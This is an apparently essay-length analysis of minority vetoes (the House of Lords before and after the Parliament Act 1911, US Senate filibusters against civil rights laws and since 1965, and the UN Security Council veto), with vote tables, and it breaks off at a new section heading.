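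On 10 August 1911 the Lords had to decide whether to insist on their amendments. Lord Morley, for the government, read out a statement that the king would create enough peers to defeat any combination against the bill. Asquith had a list of 249 candidates, according to PoliticsHome. Lansdowne advised his followers to abstain, arguing that the bill would pass anyway and that a flood of new peers would leave the Unionists with nothing. More than 300 agreed. Others, led by Lord Halsbury, preferred to make the government carry out its threat.

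Because most of the House abstained, a small group could have decided the vote. The government had only about 80 reliable votes, but it won by 131 to 114 because some Unionists voted with it to prevent the creation of peers. So did 13 archbishops and bishops, whose names appear in Hansard's division list. Hardie, in *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*, quotes George V's diary, in which the king thanked God that he was "spared any further humiliation by a creation of peers". The peers had nothing left to offer in a negotiation, unlike South Africa's white leaders, who would later negotiate for years over the vetoes they wanted.

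### What replaced the veto

The Parliament Act 1911 left the Lords three different powers, depending on the bill:

- **Money bills.** If the Lords do not pass a money bill unamended within one month, it becomes law without them. The Speaker of the Commons decides which bills count, and no court can question the decision.
- **Most other public bills.** The Lords could delay a bill but not stop it. It became law once the Commons had passed it in three successive sessions, provided that two years had gone by between its second reading in the first session and its final passage there in the third.
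- **Bills to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years.** Here the Lords kept a full veto. The act also cut the maximum from seven years to five.

The last of these is the easiest to defend. A majority that cancels elections takes away the only protection most people have, so a veto on cancelling them helps nearly everyone, whoever holds it. The Lords have not used this veto to bring down a government, and they agreed to postpone elections during both world wars.

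The delaying power kept something of Lansdowne's idea. A government early in its term could wait two years and get its way, but one near the end of its term would have to win an election before it could pass the bill. In practice, the act left the peers able to demand an election only over late bills, rather than at any time.

After the Second World War, the Labour government feared that the Lords would hold up its plan to nationalize the steel industry. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to two sessions and one year. The Lords opposed it, so the government passed it under the 1911 act, as the study site tutor2u explains. The Salisbury convention dates from the same period. Under it, the Lords do not block a bill that the governing party promised in its election manifesto. Lansdowne's successors justified this restraint by the idea of a mandate, which he had used to justify a veto.

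Governments have seldom needed to override the Lords. Seven acts became law without their consent between 1914 and 2004:

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Granted Irish Home Rule, though it never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Shortened the Lords' delay |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed trials in Britain for certain Nazi-era killings abroad |
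| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced party-list voting |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Lowered the age of consent for gay men to match everyone else's |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales |

Seven bills are too few to prove much about whom the delay protects, and governments may have dropped or softened other bills to avoid a fight with the Lords. The seven also don't follow one pattern. The delay helped an established church in 1914 and people who hunted in 2004, a minority that included dukes and farmhands. In 2000 it worked against gay men, a vulnerable minority trying to change the law.

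### The hereditary peers leave

The introduction to the 1911 act promised a second chamber "on a popular instead of hereditary basis". Britain took away most of the peers' power at once but took another 115 years to remove the last hereditary peers. The House of Lords Act 1999 expelled more than 600 of them. Tony Blair's government let 92 stay temporarily to avoid a rebellion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026).

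The House of Lords Library dates the bill to remove those 92 hereditary peers to September 2024. It received royal assent on 18 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. The Lords dropped their objections only after the government agreed to give some of the departing members seats for life. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) counts 26 such peerages announced in May 2026 and three the previous December. Even the power to delay a bill helped the Lords win concessions for themselves in both 1999 and 2026.

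The 2026 act changed who sits in the Lords but not their powers. They are still unelected and can still delay most bills for about a year. Labour says it wants to replace the chamber with one more representative of the country. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, Horne (2026), a former legal adviser to parliamentary committees, prefers gradual change. He argues that the Lords' real work is revising bills, and that they examine technical detail better than the overworked Commons does.

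## Senate filibusters against civil rights laws, 1891 to 1964

Southern members of the US Senate had a veto because the Senate had no easy way to end debate, whereas the British peers had theirs by law. A filibuster blocks a Senate vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. Between 1891 and 1964, southern Democrats used it to stop or weaken bills against lynching, job discrimination and the exclusion of Black citizens from voting. They said they were defending the rights of a minority, though for most of that time the great majority of Black people in their states could not vote.

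### An accident and a bargain

In 1789 the rules of both houses of Congress included a motion called the "previous question". In the House of Representatives today, a majority can use this motion to end debate and force a vote. The Senate dropped it in 1806. In *The history of the filibuster*, her 2010 testimony to a Senate committee, the political scientist Sarah Binder calls this a mistake. Aaron Burr, the outgoing vice president, had told the senators that their rulebook was messy and full of duplicate rules, and he gave this motion as an example. Nobody was trying to protect minorities, and Binder dates the first real filibuster to 1837.

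Scholars disagree about how much the deletion mattered. According to the National Constitution Center's *The previous question*, both sides accept that senators had seldom used the motion. Koger adds in *Aaron Burr is not to blame for the Senate filibuster* that the motion didn't end debate then. The House began using it that way only in 1811, when a majority fed up with a filibuster voted to reinterpret it. House members could still obstruct by demanding repeated roll calls or refusing to vote, and the House had more filibusters than the Senate for most of the 19th century. A narrow Republican majority ended the practice in 1890 by upholding two rulings from the Speaker. Koger thinks a Senate majority could always have done something similar. Binder and her co-author Steven Smith disagree, and she replies in Washington Monthly's *Back to 1806* (2012) that the Senate had deleted the rule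 that the House reinterpreted in 1811.

Senate leaders tried repeatedly to restore a motion to end debate by majority vote, and usually gave up when opponents threatened to filibuster the change. They succeeded in part in March 1917, after a small group of senators used a filibuster to kill President Woodrow Wilson's bill to arm merchant ships against German submarines. Wilson denounced the group, and people burned senators in effigy. On the committee that drafted a new rule, five of the six Democrats wanted to let a simple majority end debate, one Republican wanted a higher threshold, and another wanted no rule. They settled on cloture, which let two-thirds of the senators voting end debate, and the Senate adopted it by 76 to 3. According to Binder, reformers accepted the two-thirds threshold so that the minority would not block the reform.

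### How a minority stopped a bill

A civil rights bill that had passed the House could fail at several points in the Senate:

1. **In committee.** A hostile committee could refuse to send the bill to the full Senate. From 1956 James Eastland of Mississippi, a segregationist, chaired the Judiciary Committee, which handled most civil rights bills.
2. **Before the debate began.** The Senate had to agree to take up the bill, and opponents could debate that question too. They could also debate corrections to the Journal, the official record of the previous day's business. Until 1949 cloture applied only to the bill itself, so it could not end these preliminary debates.
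3. **On the floor.** Senators could speak for as long as they could stand, on almost any subject. The opponents needed only a speaker and perhaps a colleague to relieve him. The bill's supporters had to keep a majority of the Senate within reach, because an opponent could demand a count at any time and the Senate had to stop work if too few members appeared.
4. **At the cloture vote.** Sixteen senators could petition for cloture, and the vote came two days later. If it succeeded, each senator could speak for one more hour. If it failed, the debate went on.

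The filibuster also held up the Senate's other work. After a few weeks, supporters of a civil rights bill usually set it aside to pass a spending bill or go home, so most of these bills never came to a final vote.

The Senate had 96 members from 1912 to 1959, and if all of them voted, 33 could defeat cloture. The eleven states of the former Confederacy had only 22 senators, so even a united South needed eleven allies. It found them among conservative Republicans who disliked federal regulation and among senators from thinly populated western states, who thought they might someday need the filibuster themselves.

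### The elections bill of 1890

The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but by the 1880s white Democrats in the South were using violence and fraud to keep Black men from voting. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1888 and tried to stop this suppression. Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts sponsored the Federal Elections Bill, which would have let 100 voters in a congressional district petition for federal supervisors to watch the registration, the voting and the count. Federal judges would have settled disputed results. The House passed the bill on 2 July 1890 by 155 votes to 149.

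Senate Republicans put the elections bill off until December 1890 so they could pass a tariff first. Democrats then talked for a month. On 5 January 1891 some Republicans from western silver-mining states joined the Democrats in setting the bill aside for one on the currency. The vice president broke a tie to bring it back, and its sponsors kept the Senate sitting for more than 30 hours, hoping to exhaust the Democrats. When that failed, Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island proposed a rule to let a majority end the debate, and the Democrats obstructed the rule too. In late January the silver Republicans sided with the Democrats again, and the Senate dropped the elections bill for good by 35 votes to 34.

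White southerners soon replaced fraud with law. Ten of the eleven former Confederate states rewrote their constitutions between 1890 and 1908 to restrict voting, and Tennessee used ordinary statutes (Jenkins, Peck and Weaver, *Between Reconstructions*, 2010). In February 1894, Democrats, who controlled Congress and the presidency, repealed most of the old federal election laws. Republican senators could have filibustered too, but they didn't stop the repeal.

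### Lynching and fair employment

Mobs lynched more than 3,000 Black Americans between the 1880s and the 1960s, and by the early 1920s the courts had convicted fewer than one lyncher in a hundred. Leonidas Dyer, a Republican congressman from St. Louis, proposed a bill to make lynching a federal crime, punish officials who let it happen and fine the county where it happened. The House passed the bill on 26 January 1922 by about 230 votes to 119.

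Republicans held 59 of the 96 Senate seats, enough to pass the bill but not to impose cloture without Democratic votes. Southern Democrats began a filibuster on 28 November, and Oscar Underwood of Alabama, the Democratic leader, warned that the Senate would do no other business until the Republicans dropped the bill. They dropped it within a week and never tried cloture. James Weldon Johnson, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), blamed the Republicans as much as the southerners. He wrote that they had "surrendered with hardly a struggle to the lynching tactics of the Democrats".

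The next attempt to pass an anti-lynching bill came from two Democrats, Edward Costigan of Colorado and Robert Wagner of New York. Their bill reached the Senate floor in April 1935, before the House had voted on one. After six days of filibustering, a majority of senators voted to adjourn, which took the bill off the floor. President Franklin Roosevelt condemned lynching but would not fight for the bill, because southern Democrats chaired many of the committees that handled his economic program.

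In April 1937 the House passed a similar bill by 277 to 120, after its supporters collected enough signatures to force it out of committee. Koger, interviewed in *The history of the filibuster as 'Jim Crow relic'* (Jacobson 2020), says civil rights senators threatened to filibuster the Senate's adjournment until the majority leader, Alben Barkley, promised to bring the bill up. He brought it up in January 1938, and the southerners held the floor for about six weeks. Cloture failed by 37 votes to 51 in January and by 42 to 46 in February. Jenkins and colleagues name four senators who switched to support cloture between the two votes, far fewer than it needed to pass. Most Republicans voted no both times. With fewer than 20 seats, they had their own reasons to keep the filibuster. On 21 February the Senate moved on to a bill for unemployment relief.

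During the Second World War, the fight over civil rights extended to employment. In 1941 the labor leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington, and Roosevelt responded by creating a Fair Employment Practices Committee to combat discrimination in defense industries. A bill to make it permanent never reached a vote in the House because the Rules Committee split six to six. In the Senate, Dennis Chavez of New Mexico brought up his own bill in January 1946. Southern senators spent much of the next three weeks debating corrections to the Journal. Cloture won a majority on 9 February, 48 to 36, but fell eight votes short of two-thirds.

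The wartime committee closed that year, when Congress ended its funding at the urging of Richard Russell of Georgia, as *The March on Washington Movement, the Fair Employment Practices Committee* recounts. A filibuster could not have abolished a permanent agency, but this one depended on new money from Congress. Once it closed, southern senators could use the filibuster to keep Congress from creating another, and they did so twice in 1950.

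### Calhoun and the rights of the minority

Robert Elder argues, in an article listed on Bunk's *Sarah Binder*, that Calhoun, the theorist of the concurrent majority, did not invent the filibuster. Calhoun influenced southern senators mainly through his view of the Constitution. *Keeping America a White Man's Country* (Tokarz 2019), a dissertation on their speeches, finds that they used his arguments about the limits of federal power, especially in the earlier debates. *The Filibuster and the Ghost of Calhoun*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, goes further and treats the filibuster itself as the institutional form of his theory.

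The filibuster only partly resembled Calhoun's concurrent majority. Calhoun wanted the South to have a veto it could use alone. The Senate's two-thirds rule gave a veto to any 33 senators, and southerners had to recruit a third of that number from elsewhere. Progressive senators also filibustered in the 1920s and 1930s, often against what they saw as handouts to big business.

Southern senators and their allies talked about majorities much as Calhoun had. The *Logos* essay quotes Theodore Bilbo of Mississippi, who told the Senate that "without the filibuster the minority would be at the mercy of the majority". Millard Tydings of Maryland said that majority rule had caused more bloodshed and cruelty than anything else he knew of. In reply, the essay quotes James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist* that if laws needed more than a majority, an interested minority might use the requirement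 to "screen themselves from equitable sacrifices to the general weal".

The minority Bilbo represented was white Mississippians. When he entered the Senate in 1935, about half the people in his state were Black, and almost none of them could vote. Across the South, only about 3 percent of Black adults had registered to vote by 1940. White southerners were outnumbered in the country, but they controlled the governments, police and juries in their own states, and they used the filibuster as a captured veto to keep that control.

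The defense became more polished as southern senators courted the allies they needed. Russell, who led them after the war, discouraged the open racism of men like Bilbo. Tokarz groups the arguments into four kinds:

- The bill's supporters were breaking the Senate's rules or its standards of courtesy.
- Federal intervention would do permanent damage to the rights of the states.
- Civil rights organizations were to blame for the trouble.
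- Senators should leave the South to govern itself, as they would want for their own states, and should remember Reconstruction, when Congress put the defeated South under military rule.

The constitutional argument was more than a pretext. In 1883 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, restrained states, not private persons, so some northern lawyers doubted that Congress could punish a lynch mob. But southern politicians did not always want to leave race to the states. Jenkins and colleagues describe a 1912 campaign by Seaborn Roddenbery, a Georgia congressman, for a constitutional amendment against interracial marriage, which would have overridden the laws of the northern states that allowed it. The appeal to fair treatment was even weaker, because southern senators asked for freedom from outside control for their states,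 which denied that freedom to their Black citizens.

### The Civil Rights Act of 1964

By the late 1950s Russell's group could no longer stop every bill, so it concentrated on weakening them. Jenkins (2012), in *Initial Policy Breakthroughs*, calls the Civil Rights Acts of 1957 and 1960 "semi-successful". They were the first such laws since 1875, but southern Democrats had critical parts removed. Lyndon Johnson of Texas, then the majority leader, wanted to run for president, so he needed a bill that northern Democrats would credit him for and his southern colleagues could accept. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke against the 1957 bill for more than 24 hours, then a record, but it passed.

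The 1964 bill was much stronger. It banned racial segregation in hotels, restaurants and theaters and discrimination by employers, and the House passed it on 10 February by 290 votes to 130. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, kept it out of Eastland's committee. On 9 March southern senators began to filibuster the motion to take up the bill, and at the end of the month they began to filibuster the bill itself. Russell divided his followers into teams that took turns on the floor. Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota also organized the bill's supporters in shifts, so that enough senators would be present whenever an opponent demanded a quorum count.

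The filibuster lasted 60 working days, including several Saturdays. Tokarz thinks its length hurt the southerners, because after so much time to speak they could no longer complain of being silenced. Johnson, now president, refused to put the bill aside for other business. The supporters still needed Republican votes, which they got by negotiating with Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. He won amendments that gave state agencies the first chance to handle many complaints and limited when the federal government could sue.

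On 10 June the Senate voted for cloture by 71 to 29, four votes more than it needed. Twenty-seven of the 71 were Republicans. It was the first time the Senate had ended a filibuster against a civil rights bill. The filibuster had still softened the bill, which passed on 19 June by 73 to 27. Johnson signed it on 2 July after the House accepted the Senate's changes.

### Whether the filibuster was decisive

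Binder has counted 30 measures that filibusters derailed between 1917 and 1994, 15 of which concerned civil rights. The count grew out of her research with Smith for their 1997 book *Politics or Principle?*. It excludes bills that passed despite a filibuster, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The 15 civil rights measures include bills on lynching, on poll taxes (fees that some southern states charged for voting) and on discrimination in jobs, housing and voting. Several are repeated attempts to pass the same proposal.

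Putting a bill on such a list means judging that it would have survived without the filibuster. The votes on cloture offer a partial check. By 1964 the Senate had held twelve on civil rights bills:

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | Lynching | 37 | 51 | 59 |
| February 1938 | Lynching | 42 | 46 | 59 |
| November 1942 | Poll tax | 37 | 41 | 52 |
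| May 1944 | Poll tax | 36 | 44 | 54 |
| February 1946 | Fair employment | 48 | 36 | 56 |
| July 1946 | Poll tax | 39 | 33 | 48 |
| May 1950 | Fair employment | 52 | 32 | 64 |
| July 1950 | Fair employment | 55 | 33 | 64 |
| March 1960 | Civil Rights Act | 42 | 53 | 64 |
| May 1962 | Literacy tests | 43 | 53 | 64 |
| May 1962 | Literacy tests | 42 | 52 | 63 |
| June 1964 | Civil Rights Act | 71 | 29 | 67 |

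(In 1950 the rule required two-thirds of all senators, not just of those voting.)

In seven of the eleven failed cloture votes, most of the senators who voted opposed it, which seems to weaken the claim that a minority was thwarting the majority. But the votes understate how many senators would have accepted some kind of civil rights law, because some supported a bill and still refused to limit debate. In 1960 cloture lost by 42 to 53, and a month later the Senate passed the bill, by then a weak one, by 71 to 18.

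The filibuster's effect differed from bill to bill. It probably killed the Dyer bill, since the House had passed it easily and Republicans had a large majority in the Senate, although some of them doubted that it was constitutional. The fair employment bill of 1946 had a majority for cloture, but it was also stalled in the House. In 1950 the House passed a fair employment bill after removing the commission's enforcement powers, so majority rule in the Senate might have produced only a weak law. The elections bill of 1890 is the hardest to judge. A simple majority finally defeated it, and the silver Republicans cared more about currency than about Black voters. But they turned against the bill partly because the filibuster was taking up time they wanted for silver legislation.

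Koger gives good reasons to blame northern senators as well. Civil rights supporters could have held up bills that the South wanted, but apart from the threat of 1937 they generally didn't. If Koger is right that a majority could always have restricted the filibuster by a ruling, the majority chose not to for decades. Southern senators were prepared to stop the Senate for weeks over civil rights, and most northerners were unwilling to let that happen. Koger told Jacobson that northern senators had few Black constituents, whereas white voters in the South strongly supported segregation and Black southerners couldn't vote against it.

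The filibuster and northern indifference both seem to explain why civil rights bills failed, and each explanation depends on the other. Filibusters meant that passing a civil rights law took a lot of Senate time, and many northern senators were unwilling to spend that time. Under simple majority rule, their mild support might often have been enough. Indifference doesn't as easily explain the votes of 1946 and 1950, when majorities voted to end debate and still lost.

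Northern senators became more willing to vote to end filibusters as their voters changed. Millions of Black southerners moved to northern cities around the two world wars, and Jenkins notes that they came to hold the balance in many House districts. Democrats and the press gave Black voters much of the credit for Harry Truman's victory in the 1948 presidential election, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*. In the early 1960s, news pictures of police attacking peaceful demonstrators made it harder for senators outside the South to treat segregation as a southern matter. Under the two-thirds rule, civil rights supporters had to wait for a far larger majority than they needed to pass a law. The wait was longest for a law against lynching, since the House first passed a bill in 1922 and Congress did not enact one until 2022.

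## The filibuster from 1965 to 2026

After southern senators lost the fight over the Civil Rights Act, the Senate made filibusters somewhat easier to end and much easier to start. By the Senate's count, senators filed seven cloture motions in 1965–66 and 336 in 2021–22. These figures exaggerate the growth in filibusters, because many of the later motions concerned nominations that a minority could no longer block, and leaders often file a motion before anyone objects. Still, a majority leader now assumes that almost any disputed bill needs 60 votes.

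### How 60 votes became routine

In the early 1970s Mike Mansfield, still the majority leader, began running the Senate on two tracks. With every senator's consent, it could spend part of the day on a blocked bill and the rest on other business. This stopped a filibuster from holding up the Senate's other work for weeks, but it also made filibustering easier, because other senators had less reason to break the filibuster.

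In March 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold for cloture from two-thirds of the senators voting to three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when there are no vacancies. It kept the two-thirds threshold for cloture on changes to its own rules. With all 100 senators voting, a bill's supporters needed seven fewer votes than before. But the number no longer falls when senators are absent, so opponents can block cloture without voting. If fewer than 89 senators vote, the 1975 rule is harder to meet than the old one.

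The result was the silent filibuster. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa 2026) explains that senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but today one senator can simply object. The leader then has to find 60 votes or move on.

Congress created the largest exception, a procedure for budget bills called reconciliation, in 1974. It limits debate, so a bill can pass with 51 votes, but every provision must change federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. Republicans used it for the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025, and Democrats used it for climate subsidies in 2022.

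The other main exception covers nominations. Democrats ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Both used the "nuclear option", in which a simple majority overturns a ruling from the chair to set a new precedent. A majority could end the filibuster on ordinary bills the same way, even though the written rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rules change.

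Annual spending bills still need 60 votes. Because funding runs out, a minority that blocks one can shut down part of the government, not just keep things as they are. In the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained on 17 March about the 32nd day of a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. Democrats were withholding votes to get limits on immigration enforcement. Blackburn pointed out that the enforcement agency had money through 2029 from an earlier budget bill, so the people going unpaid were airport screeners and others.

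### What 41 senators represent

Wyoming had 576,851 people in the 2020 census and California had 39.5 million, and each has two senators. One way to compare groups of senators is to credit each of them with half of a state's population. The smallest possible group of 41 is then both senators from each of the 20 least populous states and one from Utah. The largest is both from each of the 20 most populous states and one from Colorado. The table also gives two groups that really did oppose a bill:

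| Senators | People represented | Share of the 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible 41 | 35.5 million | 10.7% |
| Largest possible 41 | 253.9 million | 76.8% |
| The 50 Republicans of January 2022 | 143.9 million | 43.5% |
| The 47 Democrats of March 2026 | 179.6 million | 54.3% |

(The Democrats include two independents who sit with them.)

Senators from the smallest states have never formed the bloc assumed in the 10.7 percent figure that critics of the filibuster like to cite. In early 2026 the 20 smallest states had 25 Republican senators and 15 Democrats, who rarely agreed on contested issues. Small states are also not privileged in general, since they include Mississippi and New Mexico, two of the poorest in the country. Their residents have more than their share of Senate seats, but that would be true without the filibuster. Under simple majority rule, 51 senators could defeat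 any bill while representing as little as 17 percent of the population.

In 2026, Senate Democrats were in the minority but represented a majority of the people. The filibuster can therefore either offset unequal representation or make it worse. The population figures count everyone in a state, including children and people who voted for the losing candidate, and they don't show whether the people a veto helps are rich or poor.

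### Two election bills

In January 2022 the House passed a voting rights bill backed by Democrats. It would have set national minimums for early and mail voting, restricted the drawing of districts for party advantage, and restored federal review of new voting rules in places with a history of discrimination. On 19 January cloture failed by 49 votes to 51. All 50 Democrats supported the bill, but Chuck Schumer, their leader, switched his vote to no so that he could bring it up again. He then proposed a talking filibuster for this bill, under which opponents could speak until they were unable to continue and a majority would then decide. Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democrats who supported the bill, voted with the Republicans to keep the existing rule. Without the filibuster, the bill would have passed with its 50 supporters and the Democratic vice president's tie-breaking vote.

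The Republican-backed SAVE America Act would require proof of citizenship to register and photo identification to vote. The House passed it on 11 February 2026 by 218 votes to 213, according to JURIST's *Senate bill requiring proof of citizenship stalls after procedural negotiations fail* (2026). Some Republicans wanted to make opponents keep speaking to block the bill, as Schumer had wanted in 2022, but Majority Leader John Thune ruled that out. The House had put the act's text into an unrelated Senate bill about a veterans' committee. That let Thune bring it to the floor by a majority vote of 51 to 48, but he still needed 60 votes to end debate.

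It is less clear whether the filibuster stopped this second bill. In June Republicans tried to add it to a budget bill and lost 48 to 50. Fox News named four Republicans who voted no: Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Thom Tillis. An August wire story, KERO's *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act*, reported that the bill lacked enough Republican support to pass even without the 60-vote requirement. But Collins and McConnell had voted in March to take it up, and a senator can support a bill without wanting it in the budget. Without the filibuster, it might have passed or failed by a vote or two.

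In 2022 Democrats said that Republican states were making it harder for Black and poor people to vote, and that the filibuster was again protecting such laws. Republicans called the Democrats' bill a federal takeover of a job that belonged mainly to the states, written by the party that expected to gain. By 2026 Republicans wanted national rules. Schumer told the Senate that their bill could disenfranchise more than 20 million citizens and would hurt married women whose names no longer match their birth certificates. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, answered that the bill would not disenfranchise "a single eligible citizen" and that about 70 percent of Democrats support voter ID. The polling on voter ID doesn't address Schumer's main objection, which was to the requirement for proof of citizenship.

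Marshall's state, Kansas, had tried such a requirement. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that the Kansas law had kept about 31,000 applicants off the rolls in roughly three years, nearly all of them citizens, while the state could show only 39 noncitizens who had registered over two decades. Noncitizens are sometimes registered in larger numbers, and KERO's story links to a report of a software error that registered 6,600 in New Jersey. Schumer's 20 million is close to a survey estimate of how many citizens don't have the documents readily available, though many of them could get the documents with some time and money. Still, judging by the Kansas figures, a national requirement would probably block far more citizens than noncitizens.

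On that evidence, the block of 2026 protected a vulnerable group, since people who can't register can't defend themselves by voting. The blocking senators also feared losing elections, but a selfish motive doesn't make a veto captured if it still protects the people it claims to. The block of 2022 looks captured, because it left the party already in charge of state governments free to restrict voting. It is a less clear case than the southern filibusters, though, because the bill also contained rules on districts and campaign money that had little to do with vulnerable voters.

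A more neutral defense, which would cover both blocks, is that perhaps no party should rewrite the rules of national elections alone, much as the House of Commons can't postpone an election without the Lords. The principle is reasonable, but the filibuster applies it only to Congress. State legislatures change the same rules by simple majority, often on party lines, and both blocks left them free to do so.

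### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They gained nine Senate seats and will hold 56 from January, according to *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Vanguard. They will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, but only 51 of their own members to change that rule.

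By early December, Senate Democrats had not decided whether to try to change the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, called the rule antidemocratic and suggested a talking filibuster. He told colleagues to look for Republican votes first and to discuss how much obstruction would justify a change. Schumer beat him by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised—by Chuck Schumer* reports that Schumer, asked afterwards about the filibuster, promised only that Democrats would discuss it "at great length". Mesa quotes Andy Kim of New Jersey, who called a change a double-edged sword.

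Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller change. They would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, and cut the debate allowed after cloture from 30 hours to 12. Their plan needs 67 votes to be adopted.

Democrats have a practical reason to wait before ending the filibuster. President Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so he would reject most of the bills that ending it now would let them pass. The New Republic column *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* argues for acting now anyway, partly because a change would look less like a power grab while the other party has the presidency.

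Thune, whose party kept him as leader, still defends the rule. AMAC's *Six Weeks Left*, a conservative attack on him, quotes him telling Fox News that the founders designed the Senate this way and that the filibuster "gives a minority in the country a voice". Sarah Binder's history of the rule shows that he is wrong about the founders. But he has been consistent in defending a voice for the minority. He also defended the filibuster when Trump was pressing him to end it for Republican bills, although he said he lacked the votes to end it anyway. The minority he means now is the Republicans, who will be outnumbered in Congress but will still have the president's veto to protect them.

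### Whom the rule serves over time

Thune's argument is also an appeal to self-interest, because every majority eventually loses. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, campaigned in 2022 to end the filibuster and wrote in July 2026 that he had changed his mind, according to Cole, in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. Both parties have certainly used it. Each of these measures got more votes for than against, but fewer than the 60 it needed:

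| Date | Measure | Vote | Mostly blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1978 | Make it easier to form unions | 58–41 | Republicans and southern Democrats |
| June 2006 | Repeal the estate tax | 57–41 | Democrats |
| December 2010 | Give legal status to immigrants brought as children | 55–41 | Republicans |
| April 2013 | Extend background checks on gun buyers | 54–46 | Republicans |
| April 2014 | Raise the minimum wage to $10.10 | 54–42 | Republicans |
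| January 2018 | Ban most abortions after 20 weeks | 51–46 | Democrats |
| September 2026 | Address data centers' effect on energy bills | 57–43 | Democrats |

This is a selection of cases, so it can't show which party gains more from the filibuster, but it does show that the filibuster sometimes works against the privileged. In 2006, when only the largest estates paid the estate tax, a minority of senators blocked its repeal.

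The modest data center bill had passed the House 417 to 3. Democrats said it was too weak, but Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) adds that they knew passage might help its sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, in a close race. The Republican majority was campaigning too. Its leaders expected the bill to fail, along with one on lawmakers' stock trading, and wanted Democrats on record against both, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*. When everyone expects a bill to fail, the parties don't have to find out whether they could agree on a better one.

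The filibuster may favor some people over others even if it affects the two parties roughly equally. The exceptions let a simple majority change taxes and spending and confirm judges, but a bill on wages, unions or voting usually needs 60 votes. That helps people who are content with existing federal rules. For example, employers who like the current minimum wage need only 41 senators to block an increase, even if the other 59 want one.

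The status quo can also change when Congress passes nothing. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has cut its purchasing power by about a third. The filibuster is only part of the reason the wage hasn't risen. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum did not belong in a budget bill, and when Bernie Sanders forced a vote on including it anyway, eight members of his caucus voted no.

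## The veto of the permanent members of the UN Security Council, 1945 to 2026

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and any one of them can block a resolution alone, whereas a filibuster takes 41 senators. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, elects the Council's other ten members for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions and authorize wars, and its decisions can bind every UN member, while the Assembly can usually only make recommendations.

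### The rule

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires nine of the Security Council's 15 members to vote for any decision. Except on procedural matters, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, abstaining does not block a decision, so a permanent member must vote against it to veto it.

Any seven members can also stop a draft by withholding their votes. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's "no" doesn't count as a veto if the draft gets fewer than nine votes in favor. Permanent members have sometimes vetoed the claim that a question was procedural, then vetoed the draft itself.

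Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block an amendment that would take away its veto. The British government overcame the House of Lords in 1911 because the king could create new peers, but adding permanent members to the Security Council requires the consent of the existing five.

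### The bargain of 1945

Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action. The new rule limited this veto to the great powers.

Fifty countries met at San Francisco that spring to write the Charter. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a history by the independent research group Security Council Report, quotes a joint statement made there by China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. They said the permanent members could not be expected to act on so serious a matter "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Their forces would do much of any fighting the Council ordered. They also wanted to avoid the fate of the League, which the United States had never joined.

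Smaller states objected that the veto violated the legal equality of states. Some thought naming five countries in the Charter would keep the UN from adapting as power shifted. Many accepted a veto over the use of force but not over peaceful settlement, where the Council only recommends terms to the parties. The great powers answered that even an inquiry might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. Australia's proposal to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

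Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told opponents of the veto that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but that they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. The smaller states gave in because they believed the great powers would not join without a veto.

The great powers offered a trade much like the one Barry Weingast defends within countries, in which those who could wreck the system get protection in return for taking part. They were a privileged minority, but they did not claim to be weak or to speak for the weak, so the veto did not begin as a captured one.

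### Who has used it

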